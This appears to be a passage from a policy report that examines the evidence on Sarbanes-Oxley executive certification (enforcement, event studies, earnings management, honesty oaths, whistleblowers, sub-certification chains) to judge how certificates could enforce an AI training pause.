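Prosecutors also have practical reasons to lead with fraud. A jury can understand investors losing money and executives spending it more easily than a false certificate. Scrushy's indictment listed a racing boat, a Rolls-Royce and a painting by Picasso. Adding a certification charge can still help, because it raises the possible sentence and so gives the defendant another reason to plead guilty. But jurors can also overlook it among the other charges. Scrushy's jurors had to work through a 37-page verdict form, and Steven Smith, a Chicago litigator, thought they would have struggled to focus on the one fairly simple question about the certificate.

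This overlap would be smaller under a training pause, since a secret run need not defraud anyone. If ordering the run were itself a crime, the false certificate would again add a count against the person who ordered it. It would matter most against an officer who knew about the run, had no part in it, and signed anyway. The false certificate might be that officer's only crime, whereas under Sarbanes-Oxley such an officer has usually also committed fraud by signing the report.

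### Whether so few cases mean failure

Fewer than two dozen cases in five years could mean that the authorities ignore false certificates, or that officers are too frightened to sign them. Nobody knows how many certificates were false, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

Suppose 6,000 companies file reports, half of the roughly 12,000 that the certification rule covered in 2005. Over five years, that is 30,000 company-years. If officers falsely certified the accounts in 1% of them, 300 company-years had false certificates, and 24 cases would cover at most 8% of those if each dealt with a single year. If the rate was 0.1%, only 30 company-years had false certificates, and the same 24 cases would cover 80%. An officer might reasonably risk lying if 8% of false certificates led to a case, but would be foolish to do so if 80% did.

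The fall in 2025 makes it harder to accept that deterrence explains the number of cases. Executives' behavior did not improve enough in a year to cut cases by two-thirds, so most of the drop must have come from the SEC. The smaller fall that Lacey and colleagues cited in 2005 may have had a similar cause. Deterrence also doesn't explain well why the SEC has never brought a standalone case for negligence. Careless people often haven't thought about the penalty, so there should have been some negligence cases even if the law had deterred every deliberate liar.

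Certification may still have deterred people despite this record. Smith tried to resign because he was afraid of the statute's wording, before the government had brought any cases under Section 906. Experts the Washington Post consulted in 2005 thought the threat of prison might be the main reason corporate behaviour had improved since the Act, although the SEC had brought only a handful of certification cases by then.

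That fear may not last. In August 2002, executives could not know how the government would use Section 906. Their lawyers can now tell them about Scrushy's acquittal, Block's 18-month sentence and the SEC's neglect of large companies. Charna Sherman, a white-collar defence lawyer, said after the Scrushy verdict that the Act "doesn't have the teeth" Congress had intended, and the civil record since mostly supports her.

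A certification for a training pause would also benefit at first from being new. A pause of only a year or two might end before anyone learned how seldom the government prosecuted. But AI executives would have good lawyers from the first day, and those lawyers would look to Sarbanes-Oxley to predict how likely prosecution was. A longer pause would need an enforcer willing to bring a case over a careless certification early on, preferably against a large developer. The SEC has not done that in more than twenty years.

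## Whether company reports became more honest once officers had to sign

Certification could have improved companies' accounts even though the authorities rarely punished false certificates, because officers may have checked the figures before signing and so left nothing to punish. That effect is hard to measure because Sarbanes-Oxley covered every US public company within weeks, leaving researchers no similar companies whose officers didn't have to sign. The closest comparison comes from the SEC's order of June 27, 2002, which covered only large companies.

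### The oath of August 2002

The SEC's *Order Requiring the Filing of Sworn Statements* covered companies with annual revenue above $1.2 billion, and in July 2002 the SEC listed 947 of them. It posted the officers' oaths, or their explanations for not swearing, on its website as they arrived, so investors could see who had sworn and when.

A week before the main deadline of August 14, officers at only 87 of the 704 companies facing it had filed certifications, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Few Firms Rushing to Certify Results*. But Hirtle (2005) reports in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* that more than 95% of the companies certified in time. The rest were in bankruptcy or had accounting problems that the press had already covered.

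Several researchers then ran event studies, which measure how a company's share price responds to a piece of news. They first estimate how closely the share usually follows the market, and then calculate

abnormal return = actual return − return expected from the market's movement that day.

If a share usually moves 1.2 times as much as the market, and the market rises 1%, the expected return is 1.2%. If the share rises 1.7%, the extra 0.5 percentage points are the abnormal return, which the researcher attributes to the news.

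*Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) studied 688 companies that faced the August deadline. It found no abnormal return when officers certified, and none on August 15 for companies whose officers had failed to certify. Trading volume and price volatility did not change significantly either. Haslem's explanation, in Yeager's *FSU researcher* (2007), was that the market "had already sorted out which were good or bad".

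Chang, Chen and colleagues studied the same order in *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) and reached the opposite conclusion. Shares of certifying companies rose on average, and the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices for them narrowed, a sign that dealers worried less about trading with someone better informed. The gains were larger at companies that were under investigation, had used Arthur Andersen as their auditor, or booked revenue aggressively. This pattern is believable because an oath should reassure investors most at such companies. But since two careful teams disagree about whether there was any average effect, it was probably small.

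### The banks that certified first

Hirtle looked only at bank holding companies (companies that own banks), because outsiders find it hard to judge the quality of a bank's loans. The order covered 44 of them, and Hirtle studied 40, all of which certified.

On the day a bank certified, its shares rose about 0.2% to 0.3% more than expected, which could easily be chance. The first two banks to certify, North Fork and Hibernia, gained more than 2% on July 31, and banks that had not yet certified also rose that day. Hirtle reasoned that the first two certificates had led investors to expect the others, and therefore added each bank's abnormal return on July 31 to its return on its own certification day. The total was between 0.85% and 1%, and it was larger at banks with more commercial loans and at banks whose debt the two main rating agencies graded differently.

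The next 25 largest banks, which the order did not cover, had no significant abnormal returns on those days. Over the following year or so, analysts' profit forecasts for the certifying banks converged more than those for the other 25, which suggests that the certifying banks' profits had become a little easier to predict.

The result depends heavily on returns from July 31, the day after President Bush signed Sarbanes-Oxley. Hirtle's reason for adding that day is sensible, but it came from looking at the pattern in the data, and dropping three banks with other news left only 37. The 25 comparison banks make it less likely that the Act itself moved the prices. However, Section 906 took effect as soon as the president signed, so officers of those banks were also attaching short certificates carrying criminal penalties to the reports they filed in August. Hirtle is therefore comparing banks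 whose officers signed the certificate and swore a public oath with banks whose officers only signed the certificate.

Who signs may matter too. Zhang and Wiersema (2009) found that investors responded better to certification by chief executives who owned more of the company's shares and sat on other companies' boards. Such executives have more to lose from a scandal, although investors may simply have trusted prominent people.

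### What share prices can and cannot show

The movement of a share price on certification day measures how much the certificate surprised investors. Suppose they think there is a 95% chance that a company's officers will certify, and that a failure to certify would cut the share price from $100 to $80. The share trades at

0.95 × $100 + 0.05 × $80 = $99

and rises by 1% when the officers certify. If investors are 99.5% sure, it trades at $99.90 and rises by only 0.1%, which would be very hard to pick out from ordinary daily movements. Most companies in the summer of 2002 were probably closer to the second case.

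So the oath may have affected the accounts even though share prices didn't react. Investors who had expected a clean certificate all along would have had no reason to bid up the shares in August, even if staff had spent July correcting errors.

Event studies also remove any effect that the oaths had on the market as a whole. The S&P 500 rose 4% on August 14 as the statements came in, and domain-b's *American CEOs swear to reassure investors* (2002) attributed the rise to the oaths. This is weak evidence, because news reports readily offer explanations for a day's rise in share prices. But if the oaths did reassure investors about big companies in general, an event study would have subtracted most of that effect.

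A rise in share prices after certification doesn't prove that the reports were honest either. An event study measures investors' reaction to a certificate whether it is true or false, as HealthSouth's was in August 2002. Hirtle's study of banks shows at most that investors found the oaths reassuring.

### Fewer doubtful accounting entries, more doubtful business decisions

Other researchers have looked for signs of earnings management in the accounts, which means steering reported profit toward a desired figure. A company can do this through accruals, accounting entries that record income or costs at a different time from when the cash is received or paid. For example, a company that sells on credit must estimate how many customers will never pay. A lower estimate raises this year's profit, and nobody can prove it wrong for some time.

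Cohen, Dey and Lys (2007), in *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, examined 8,157 non-financial companies from 1987 to 2005. For each industry and year, they estimated the accruals that a company would normally have, given its sales growth and its property and equipment. They called the remainder discretionary:

discretionary accruals = actual accruals − normal accruals,

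with everything measured as a share of the company's assets in the previous year. A large remainder in either direction suggests manipulation, since an entry that inflates profit this year usually has to reverse later.

Discretionary accruals grew steadily until the scandals, jumped in 2000 and 2001, and fell significantly after the Act. Most of the fall was in entries that increased profit. The same happened at the companies with the most obvious motive to inflate profit, those that had only just matched the previous year's profit, met analysts' forecasts or avoided a loss.

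Managers can also change reported profit through real business decisions. They can offer discounts so that customers buy in December instead of January, or cut spending on research and advertising. A manufacturer can raise reported profit by making more than it sells. Suppose a factory has $10 million of fixed costs and makes and sells 100,000 units a year, so each unit carries $100 of those costs. If the factory makes 125,000 units and still sells 100,000, each carries only $80, and the fixed costs charged against this year's profit fall from $10 million to $8 million. The other $2 million stays on the balance sheet as part of the value of the 25,000 unsold units.

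Cohen and colleagues found that this kind of manipulation had been declining before the Act and increased significantly after it. They think companies switched methods because auditors and regulators are less likely to challenge a decision about production or prices than an accounting estimate. They cite a survey by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal in which 80% of participants said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet a profit target.

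An officer who cuts the research budget to hit a target can truthfully certify the accounts. If Cohen and colleagues are right, part of the Act's effect was to move manipulation to decisions the certificate does not cover, at some cost to shareholders. A training pause could have the same problem. A developer's officers could truthfully certify that no run passed 10^26 operations while the developer put its effort into runs that stop just short of the limit.

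Discretionary accruals are a rough measure. They do identify known offenders, since all but one of the companies in the accounting scandals ranked near the top in 2000 and 2001. But when Cohen and colleagues read the financial statements of 12 companies with extreme values, they found that more than half had large write-offs or restructuring charges, which can be legitimate.

Later work has made the findings less secure. Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020), in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, supported many of the original conclusions but only partly replicated the results. The decline in accrual management and the rise in real earnings management both depended partly on how the analysis was set up, and companies substituted one for the other less after the Act than before it. Lobo and Zhou (2006), in *Did Conservatism in Financial Reporting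 Increase after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act?*, also found lower discretionary accruals after the Act, as well as more conservative accounts, which recognize bad news sooner than good. Wilson, using the accounts of more than 4,000 companies from 2000 to 2005, found no improvement in the quality of reported earnings. On balance, the evidence modestly favors some reduction in accounting manipulation.

### Why the signature cannot be separated from everything else

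Officers' certificates were one of many changes in those years that could have made finance departments more cautious. The same Act created a new board to oversee auditors, stopped audit firms from selling most consulting services to the companies they audited, required independent audit committees and lengthened prison sentences for fraud. Audits of financial controls began at larger companies in late 2004. Arthur Andersen also collapsed, and television news covered the charges against well-known executives.

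The accounts might also have improved without any new law. Cohen and colleagues found that manipulation through accruals had risen alongside executives' pay in shares and options. A falling stock market may have reduced what executives could gain by inflating profits. Cohen and colleagues wrote that whether the Act or the bad publicity and prosecutions caused the decline in manipulation "cannot be inferred from this analysis".

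A doctoral thesis at the University of Hawaii, *The Sarbanes-Oxley act and mitigation of earnings management*, comes closer to isolating the effect of the signature because it tests the SEC's June order as well as the Act. Discretionary accruals usually changed significantly between the period before certification and the period of certification, but not afterwards. Officers may have been careful while the order was new and newspapers were counting who had certified. The accruals finding is fragile because it held under one common calculation method but not another. The thesis also found no consistent evidence that companies that certified late had been inflating their profits, so a regulator would be unwise to read much into a certificate that arrives on the last day.

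Another approach is to study companies that could choose whether to certify. *Do Ceo/Cfo Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) found that companies that certified voluntarily were less likely to inflate their earnings. This could easily be because honest companies were more willing to sign. That would fit Romano's proposal to make certification optional, but the finding is weak evidence about whether forcing a dishonest company to certify would change its accounts.

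### Chief executives who kept their jobs

A rule that formally makes executives accountable could protect them in practice. *The Certification Effect of New Legislation* (Pozner, Mohliver and Moore, 2022) examines whether companies replaced their chief executives within a year of announcing a restatement, a correction of accounts they had already published. Companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares were exempt from Section 404, the provision on financial controls, and the paper compares them with slightly larger companies that were not. Officers in both groups still had to certify their accounts.

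The main sample was 84 companies, none with more than $150 million of publicly held shares.

| | Chief executives replaced before the Act | Chief executives replaced after the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt from Section 404 | 1 of 6 (17%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |
| Subject to Section 404 | 6 of 27 (22%) | 8 of 34 (24%) |

Pozner and colleagues report that exempt companies became 45% more likely to replace the chief executive after a restatement, while companies subject to Section 404 became 26% less likely to. They argue that being subject to the stricter rule makes a company look respectable even when its accounts turn out to be wrong, so an exempt company has more need to fire its chief executive to show that it takes the problem seriously. They found no similar change for chief financial officers, who are closer to the accounts but whose departure attracts less attention. This fits the idea that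 the dismissals were mainly for show.

The 45% and 26% figures both come from a statistical model that adjusts for company size, profits, press coverage and the seriousness of the restatement. The 45% is an estimate, in percentage points, of how much the rate at exempt companies rose relative to the rate at non-exempt companies. The 26% fall does not appear in the raw counts, where the rate at non-exempt companies rose slightly, from 22% to 24%. The figure for exempt companies before the Act is based on a single dismissal, so one more would have doubled it.

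The study's dates also cast doubt on the idea that control audits protected chief executives. Pozner and colleagues count every restatement after July 30, 2002, as post-Act, and their data end in June 2006. For more than half of that time, the larger companies did not yet have these audits. Pozner and colleagues argue that being subject to a stricter law can be enough to reassure people, but that is a lot to expect from a requirement not yet in force.

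Two checks support the study's result. The effect appeared at the real threshold of $75 million but not at the false thresholds of $60 million and $90 million that Pozner and colleagues tested, and it held in a narrower sample of 50 companies. They avoid calling the Act a failure, and cite their earlier study of a broader set of companies, which found that the Act made chief executives more likely to lose their jobs after a restatement.

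The finding is suggestive at best, but the mechanism is plausible and would apply to certificates at least as well as to control audits. After a breach of a training pause, a developer could produce two years of signed certificates as evidence that its chief executive had done everything the law required. A board that wanted to keep the chief executive could use them to justify its decision. A pause law could guard against this by stating that a certificate is no defense if the signer had not checked the records it describes.

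### Whether signing itself makes people honest

Signing might also make people feel morally obliged to be honest, even without the threat of prison. The best-known evidence for this was a 2012 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which reported that people filled in tax and insurance forms more honestly if they signed a declaration of truthfulness before entering the figures instead of after.

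Later experiments did not reproduce the result. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020), whose authors included all five from the original paper, reported no effect in five related experiments, and then none in a larger, preregistered repeat of one of the original experiments. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021, after other researchers found strong evidence that someone had fabricated the data in its insurance experiment.

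Everyone in that comparison signed somewhere, so its failure shows only that the position of the signature doesn't matter much. *Collective Honesty?* compared signing with not signing in an experiment that paid people for the number puzzles they claimed to have solved. Among people working alone, 2 of the 20 who signed at the top of the form exaggerated their scores, compared with 9 of the 23 who did not sign. The difference is big, but the groups were so small that one more cheat among the signers would have left the result short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

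Oaths have a better record. *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* tested the effect of offering future managers a truth-telling oath before a game in which they could profit by misleading another player. The share of dishonest messages fell from 56% to 41%, though the statistical evidence for an overall drop was weak. The oath worked much better against lies that hurt the other player than against lies that benefited both. This is a little discouraging for a training pause, since people who secretly continue a training run may well believe that everyone will benefit.

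*Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, which reports a larger set of experiments, found a much smaller effect. An oath reduced the odds of dishonesty by about a fifth, so if half the people would lie without it, about 44% would lie with it. In one experiment, the oath made people less honest.

The most thorough test of honesty oaths is by Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*. They asked 44 researchers to propose and select oaths, then tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States, who played an online game in which they could keep more money by evading tax. Ten of the oaths raised tax compliance by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points compared with no oath. The other eleven produced no statistically significant improvement. Neither the experts nor ordinary people could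 predict which wording would work best, so the drafters of a certificate should probably test several versions rather than rely on their own judgment.

Even the best of these effects would do little to make a certificate more informative. In the invented example of the regulator who starts out 90% confident, suppose better wording cut the share of dishonest officers who sign by 8.5 points, from 90% to 81.5%. A signature would then raise the regulator's confidence to about 92%, instead of about 91%. A refusal would become more informative, lowering it to 49% instead of 64%.

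Officers at an AI developer would also have far more to gain from lying than people playing a tax game for small sums, and they would face pressure from colleagues and a real penalty if caught. The participants in these experiments took the oath before deciding whether to cheat, while an officer certifies a quarter that has already ended. By then the prohibited run may be weeks old, and telling the truth means confessing to it. A pause could match the experiments more closely by having officers also sign a promise at the start of each quarter, when they can still keep it.

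## How fraud came to light at companies whose officers had certified

A certificate can help expose a violation if an officer finds it while checking the records before signing, or if someone who is afraid to sign confesses to it. It can also make punishment easier after somebody else has exposed the violation. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, employees, auditors, journalists and regulators have exposed many frauds, but there are very few that the certificate clearly helped expose.

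### Who reveals frauds

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at US companies with more than $750 million in assets. They started from shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004 and dropped those that courts dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. They then read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first brought the problem to light. Sometimes they disagreed with the press about who that was. Newspapers usually called Sherron Watkins, an Enron employee, the whistleblower in that case, but they credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal with revealing the fraud.

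The companies' own managers or directors revealed 64 of the frauds. The table covers the other 152 and separates those that ended before Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley in July 2002 from those that ended afterwards.

| Who revealed the fraud | All 152 cases | 114 cases that ended before the Act | 38 cases that ended after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17% | 18% | 13% |
| Short sellers | 14% | 16% | 11% |
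| Financial analysts | 14% | 14% | 13% |
| Journalists | 13% | 15% | 8% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 13% | 11% | 18% |
| Auditors | 11% | 6% | 24% |
| SEC | 7% | 5% | 11% |
| Clients, competitors, shareholders and law firms | 11% | 14% | 3% |

The figure for short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls, is less certain than the others. Short sellers seldom admit to exposing a company, so Dyck and colleagues credited them whenever bets against the company had been unusually high in the three months before the fraud came out. That raised the short sellers' count from 5 cases to 22.

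Three-quarters of the 152 frauds were over before any officer signed a Sarbanes-Oxley certificate. Among the other 38, the main change was that the share brought to light by auditors roughly quadrupled. The Act had made auditors more independent of management and given them more to check, and a new auditing standard on fraud came in the same autumn. Any of these could explain the increase.

Employees revealed a smaller share of frauds after the Act, mostly because the auditors' share grew. Excluding the auditors' cases, the employees' share went from 20% to 17%, which is hardly a change given that the later figure is based on five cases. If certification had frightened many finance staff into confessing, the employees' share should have risen.

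One of those five is presumably HealthSouth, whose former finance chief went to the authorities in March 2003. Fear of the certificate is therefore known to have contributed in one case out of 38. The true number could be higher, because Dyck and colleagues were not looking for the effects of certification. If an officer found a fraud while preparing to sign and made the company announce it, the case would probably be among the 64 that managers or directors revealed, which the study does not divide by date. Most of those 64 cases followed a change of management or a financial crisis. The study would not include a fraud that an officer stopped before it became public.

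### Why employees spoke up

Fear of legal liability seems to have mattered in about a third of the cases with a named employee whistleblower. Most of these people had not signed a Sarbanes-Oxley certificate, so the fear arose without one, but these cases make it plausible that a certificate could push a few more people to talk.

Some of the whistleblowers were newcomers. At the telecommunications company ICG, a new chief executive forced the company to reveal its misconduct and resigned within months of starting. At Cendant, a travel and property group formed by a merger, accounting staff exposed the fraud while they were absorbing a newly acquired business. Newcomers had no part in the violation and do not want to take responsibility for it. A pause law could therefore also require every new certifying officer to review and sign for the previous year's computing records. A new head of research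 would then have a strong reason to report a run that a predecessor had hidden.

In 82% of the cases where the employee who revealed the fraud was named, that employee was reportedly fired, quit under duress or ended up with significantly different responsibilities. Employees revealed a much larger share of frauds where they could expect a reward. Under the False Claims Act, a person who reports a fraud against the federal government can collect 15% to 30% of the money recovered, and such claims are common in health care. Employees revealed 7 of the 17 health care frauds (41%), compared with 14% in other industries. The health care sample is small, but the difference remained when Dyck and colleagues controlled for how heavily the government regulated each industry and how many layers of management it had.

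The table also shows that short sellers, analysts and journalists revealed 41% of the frauds, mostly without inside information. They could analyze published accounts, follow industry trends or notice that a company's story did not make sense. This is less encouraging for a training pause, because a secret training run produces no published accounts, so detection would depend more on employees, auditors and inspectors.

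### Frauds that nobody finds

Studies of detected frauds leave out the ones that succeeded. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated their number from the collapse of Arthur Andersen. After Enron, about a fifth of large public companies had to replace Andersen as their auditor, and everybody from the new auditors to the newspapers examined them with unusual suspicion. If these companies had been no more dishonest than others, the extra frauds that came out at them indicate how many remained hidden elsewhere. In simplified form,

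share of frauds normally found ≤ (rate at which frauds emerged at other companies) / (rate at which frauds emerged at former Andersen clients).

If frauds emerged at 2% of other companies and at 6% of Andersen's former clients, then at most a third of frauds are found in normal times. This is an upper limit because the extra scrutiny of the former clients may still have missed some frauds. If 7.5% of those clients had really committed fraud, the share found in normal times would fall to 2/7.5, or about 27%.

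With the real data, Dyck and colleagues put the share at about one-third, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. The estimate varies with the definition of fraud, from 29% for frauds that auditors detected to 52% for cases in which the SEC took action over accounting. They also estimate that 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. The weak point is the assumption that Andersen's clients were typical. Earlier studies support it, but if those clients were worse than average, there is less hidden fraud than the estimate implies.

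The method uses only frauds that began before December 2001, when certification was not yet required, so it can't be used to tell whether certificates improved the odds of detection. It does make the SEC's record look worse. If 10% of 6,000 companies commit fraud each year, there are 3,000 company-years of fraud over five years. The 24 certification cases would cover at most 0.8% of them if each case dealt with a single year. Many of those frauds would not involve a knowingly false certificate, since the 10% includes misleading statements outside the accounts and nobody has proved intent. If only one in ten did, the cases would still cover no more than 8%.

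A law can still be worth having even if it exposes almost no fraud. Dyck and colleagues calculate that Sarbanes-Oxley as a whole would have paid for itself if it cut the share of companies starting frauds by one percentage point, a tenth of the estimated total. Studies of company accounts could easily miss a reduction that small.

### Lower losses where managers certify

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, publishes a survey of its members' cases every two years. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips exposed 43% of the cases, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Internal audits exposed 15%, and confessions about 1%.

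Management was certifying the financial statements at 76% of the victim organizations when the fraud took place. The median loss at these organizations was $100,000, compared with $148,000 at those without certification, and the typical fraud lasted 12 months instead of 18. If certification caused the difference, it cut losses by about a third.

The survey doesn't show that certification itself reduces losses, because all 18 of the anti-fraud measures it covered were associated with lower losses. These included programs that offer employees counseling for drug, family or money problems. Organizations with those programs lost 36% less, a slightly bigger difference than for certification. For hotlines, internal audit departments and outside audits, the difference was 33%. Such similar figures suggest that each measure is partly a sign of a well-run organization, which probably has most of the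 others too.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose certification has no effect, and a fraud costs $100,000 on average at a well-run organization and $200,000 at a badly run one. If 80% of the organizations that certify are well run, but only 30% of the others are, the average losses are

with certification: 0.8 × $100,000 + 0.2 × $200,000 = $120,000

without certification: 0.3 × $100,000 + 0.7 × $200,000 = $170,000.

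The organizations that certify lose 29% less, although the certificates did nothing.

Size is one difference that could mislead in this way. Managers certified at 86% of organizations with at least 100 employees but at only 42% of smaller ones. ACFE also asked each investigator for the largest case they had worked on in the period, so the sample of frauds is not random. The sample includes only victims, and without knowing how many organizations with certification had no fraud, nobody can tell from the 76% whether certification prevents it.

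Most of these cases have little to do with certificates. Ninety percent involved an employee stealing or misusing the employer's property, while only 6% involved false financial statements, which managers certify. A secret training run would be more like financial statement fraud, since senior people would probably order it for the company's benefit. Financial statement frauds lasted a median of 24 months before anyone detected them. Officers at a US public company would sign about eight rounds of certificates in that time.

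### Whether officers admitted problems before they were caught

When a company has to correct its accounts, researchers can check whether it had already disclosed a material weakness in its controls.

*How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2012) examines companies whose accounting errors could be linked to weak controls. Only a minority had acknowledged the weakness while their accounts were wrong, and that share fell over time. Companies that needed outside financing were less likely to admit a weakness, perhaps because they had more to lose by alarming investors.

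A later study by Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu examined 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and the end of 2010. According to a press release from the American Accounting Association, 134 of them, or about one in five, had reported a material weakness beforehand. In the release, one of the researchers recalled that companies had reported more weaknesses just after the Act, when people still remembered seeing executives in handcuffs. Lacey and colleagues had expected this effect to fade.

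Officers at the other 525 companies were not necessarily lying. Some of the errors may not have involved a material weakness, and officers can't disclose a weakness that nobody has noticed. *Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls* examines 56 companies where management and the auditor both overlooked material weaknesses at first, and which reported them only in amended control reports. But the officers' ignorance of a material weakness is a weak defense of certification, because it means the evaluation they certified had failed to find it. If they did know about the weakness, the duty to certify had not made them disclose it.

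The one-in-five figure probably understates how often certification works, because the sample includes only companies whose accounts turned out to be wrong. A company whose officers found and repaired a weakness before it caused an error would not have restated, so it would not be in the sample. Some officers did disclose weaknesses under Section 302 alone, and Ge and McVay studied companies that had done so from August 2002 onward.

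For a training pause, the equivalent of a material weakness would be a gap in the developer's monitoring, such as a group of chips missing from the job log. A regulator should not assume that a clean certificate means there are no such gaps. It could test the certificates by secretly arranging for one or two employees to run a harmless unlogged job, then checking whether the job appears in the next certificate.

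### Refusals to sign

One documented case of an officer trying to refuse comes from HealthSouth, but it is an imperfect example because he signed and kept quiet for another seven months. One case can't establish how often refusals expose misconduct, and a longer list would not help much, since most refusals would happen in private. The company might correct the figures, or the officer might resign, citing personal reasons, and a more compliant successor might sign. The public would usually hear about a refusal only if the fraud later ended in court, so a list of known refusals would consist mostly of those that had failed to stop the fraud.

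The SEC's order of June 2002 produced a more complete record, because the agency posted every sworn statement and explanation it received. But the few companies that failed to certify in time were already known to be in trouble, so investors learned little from the missing statements.

Corrections that officers make before signing are harder to trace. Nicor, a gas company, and the drug maker Bristol-Myers Squibb both restated their earnings around the time of the oath, but neither is a clear example of an officer discovering a fraud while preparing to sign. Dyck and colleagues credit an anonymous letter with revealing the fraud at Nicor, and a trade newsletter, the Cancer Letter, with revealing the one at Bristol-Myers Squibb. The newsletter may have exposed a different problem from the one behind the restatement, and the oath may have made both companies act faster.

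A pause regulator could keep much better records than this. If each signer had to send the certificate or a refusal directly to the regulator, along with any violations found while preparing it, researchers could count after a year or two how many refusals had led to the discovery of a breach.

### When punishment discourages confession

Once a fraud is public, an officer's earlier admission of weak controls can be more useful against them than the certificate itself. Rice, Weber and Wu found that companies that had disclosed weaknesses tended to fare worse after a restatement than those that had not. According to Global Compliance News' *Study Disclosing Internal Control Weaknesses May Backfire* (2015), they suggest that managers who had disclosed a weakness could no longer plausibly claim to have been unaware of it. The pattern was weaker for SEC sanctions.

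Part of this could be because companies that disclosed weaknesses had more serious problems to begin with. If the explanation is right, however, it creates a conflict between using a certificate to punish people and using it to get them to speak up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a known weakness has a 20% chance of leading to a restatement. The restatement would cost the officer 20 units if the weakness had stayed secret and 30 if the officer had disclosed it. Disclosure also costs 1 unit straight away in awkward questions. The expected costs are

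keeping quiet: 0.20 × 20 = 4

disclosing: 0.20 × 30 + 1 = 7.

An officer who thinks only about these costs will keep quiet. Disclosure would be as good as concealment if it led to repairs that cut the chance of a restatement to 10%, since 0.10 × 30 + 1 = 4. It would be better if the law raised the penalty for a concealed weakness above 35 units or reduced the penalty for a disclosed one below 15.

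The SEC brought few cases against careless signers, which suggests that the higher penalty for false certification was weakly enforced under Sarbanes-Oxley. For a training pause, the lower penalty for disclosing a problem may be easier to deliver. An officer who reports that 2,000 chips went unlogged for a month could receive a short inspection and a deadline for fixing the log, with no fine unless the inspectors found prohibited training. An officer who knew about the same gap and signed a clean certificate anyway would face prosecution, even if the chips had not been used for prohibited training.

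## Whether engineers should sign as well as executives

Officers can report that 2,000 chips went unlogged only if someone who works with the chips tells them. At a large company, the two officers who sign under Sarbanes-Oxley see very few of the records they certify, so most public companies have a chain of sub-certifications signed by employees below them. The law behind a training pause could let each developer decide how to arrange that chain, or it could require some of the people in it to certify to the regulator as well.

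### How the chain works

In September 2002, when the rules were new, the law firm Ropes & Gray (2002) suggested that the two officers write to everyone with a direct role in preparing the report and explain what the certification was for. That memo has since developed into a routine questionnaire, which the finance department usually sends after each quarter to the managers whose parts of the business feed into the report. The managers confirm that they followed the controls in their own area and mention anything the report should disclose. The officers sign after the answers are in.

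EY's *Optimizing your sub-certification process for resilience and disruption* (2026) reports a survey the accounting firm ran with the Society for Corporate Governance in late 2025. Of the 102 companies, 92% had a formal sub-certification process. Half of the respondents collected signatures from 11 to 30 people, and a quarter from 51 or more. Morrison's *Benchmarking* (2018) summarizes an earlier survey of about 100 companies, in which 19% had more than 50 signers, so the number of signers may have grown a little.

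Most certification chains stop well above the people who make the accounting entries. In EY's survey, 71% of respondents collected signatures from other top executives and 66% from senior vice presidents, but only 20% from directors and 9% from managers. Half also included "control owners", the people responsible for particular checks. In a training pause, the engineer who maintains the job log would be a control owner.

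Many companies run the process rather casually. About two-thirds send everyone the same questionnaire, so the head of tax and the head of human resources answer identical questions. Only 3% give signers regular mandatory training, and about a third have no formal way of examining concerns. Many respondents said that the process had rarely or never turned up a concern, though one added that it can start a conversation or lead to edits in a draft. Staff may fix problems before they sign, or they may sign without thinking, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

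Sub-certifications are voluntary, so no law prescribes what happens when someone refuses to sign one. In *One More Anniversary*, the securities lawyer Dave Lynn (2022) advises companies to plan for refusals. The University of California, Santa Barbara, has a plan for the deans and department heads who certify its annual accounts. It directs its controller and a vice chancellor to presume that a refusal reflects a systemic problem in that person's unit. They talk to the dean, decide whether to widen the audit, and should tell the chancellor. A dean who signs with a stated exception gets a milder response, in which the same two officials assess how much the exception matters.

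### Bringing facts up and passing blame down

The argument for a chain of certifications is that it gets facts to someone with the authority to act on them. A head of training who has to sign for the quarter's runs has an occasion to tell the chief executive about any run that worries them. The chief executive then has a written warning on file and can't plausibly claim ignorance later.

A sub-certification that reports no problems helps protect the officer who relies on it. Lynn recommends sub-certifications partly because they are evidence of the officer's state of mind. It is harder to prove that the officer knew the report was false if thirty subordinates had stated in writing that it was true. The more specific their statements are, the better they protect the officer. A chief executive whose staff lied deserves that protection, but one who made it clear that bad news was unwelcome would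 have the same signed statements to rely on.

In 2004 the SEC tested how far an officer can rely on a subordinate when it sued Cedric Kushner Promotions, a New York boxing promoter with six full-time employees. In May 2003 the company was about to miss the deadline for its annual report, and its auditors kept warning that they hadn't finished. According to the SEC's complaint, the company filed anyway, with forged auditors' reports and accounts that misstated its total assets by more than 100%. Cedric Kushner, the chief executive, allegedly signed the report and the Section 302 certificate without reading either, relying on the word of Steven Angel, a 27-year-old director who had brought him the documents. The SEC argued that Kushner had a duty to take reasonable steps to check them.

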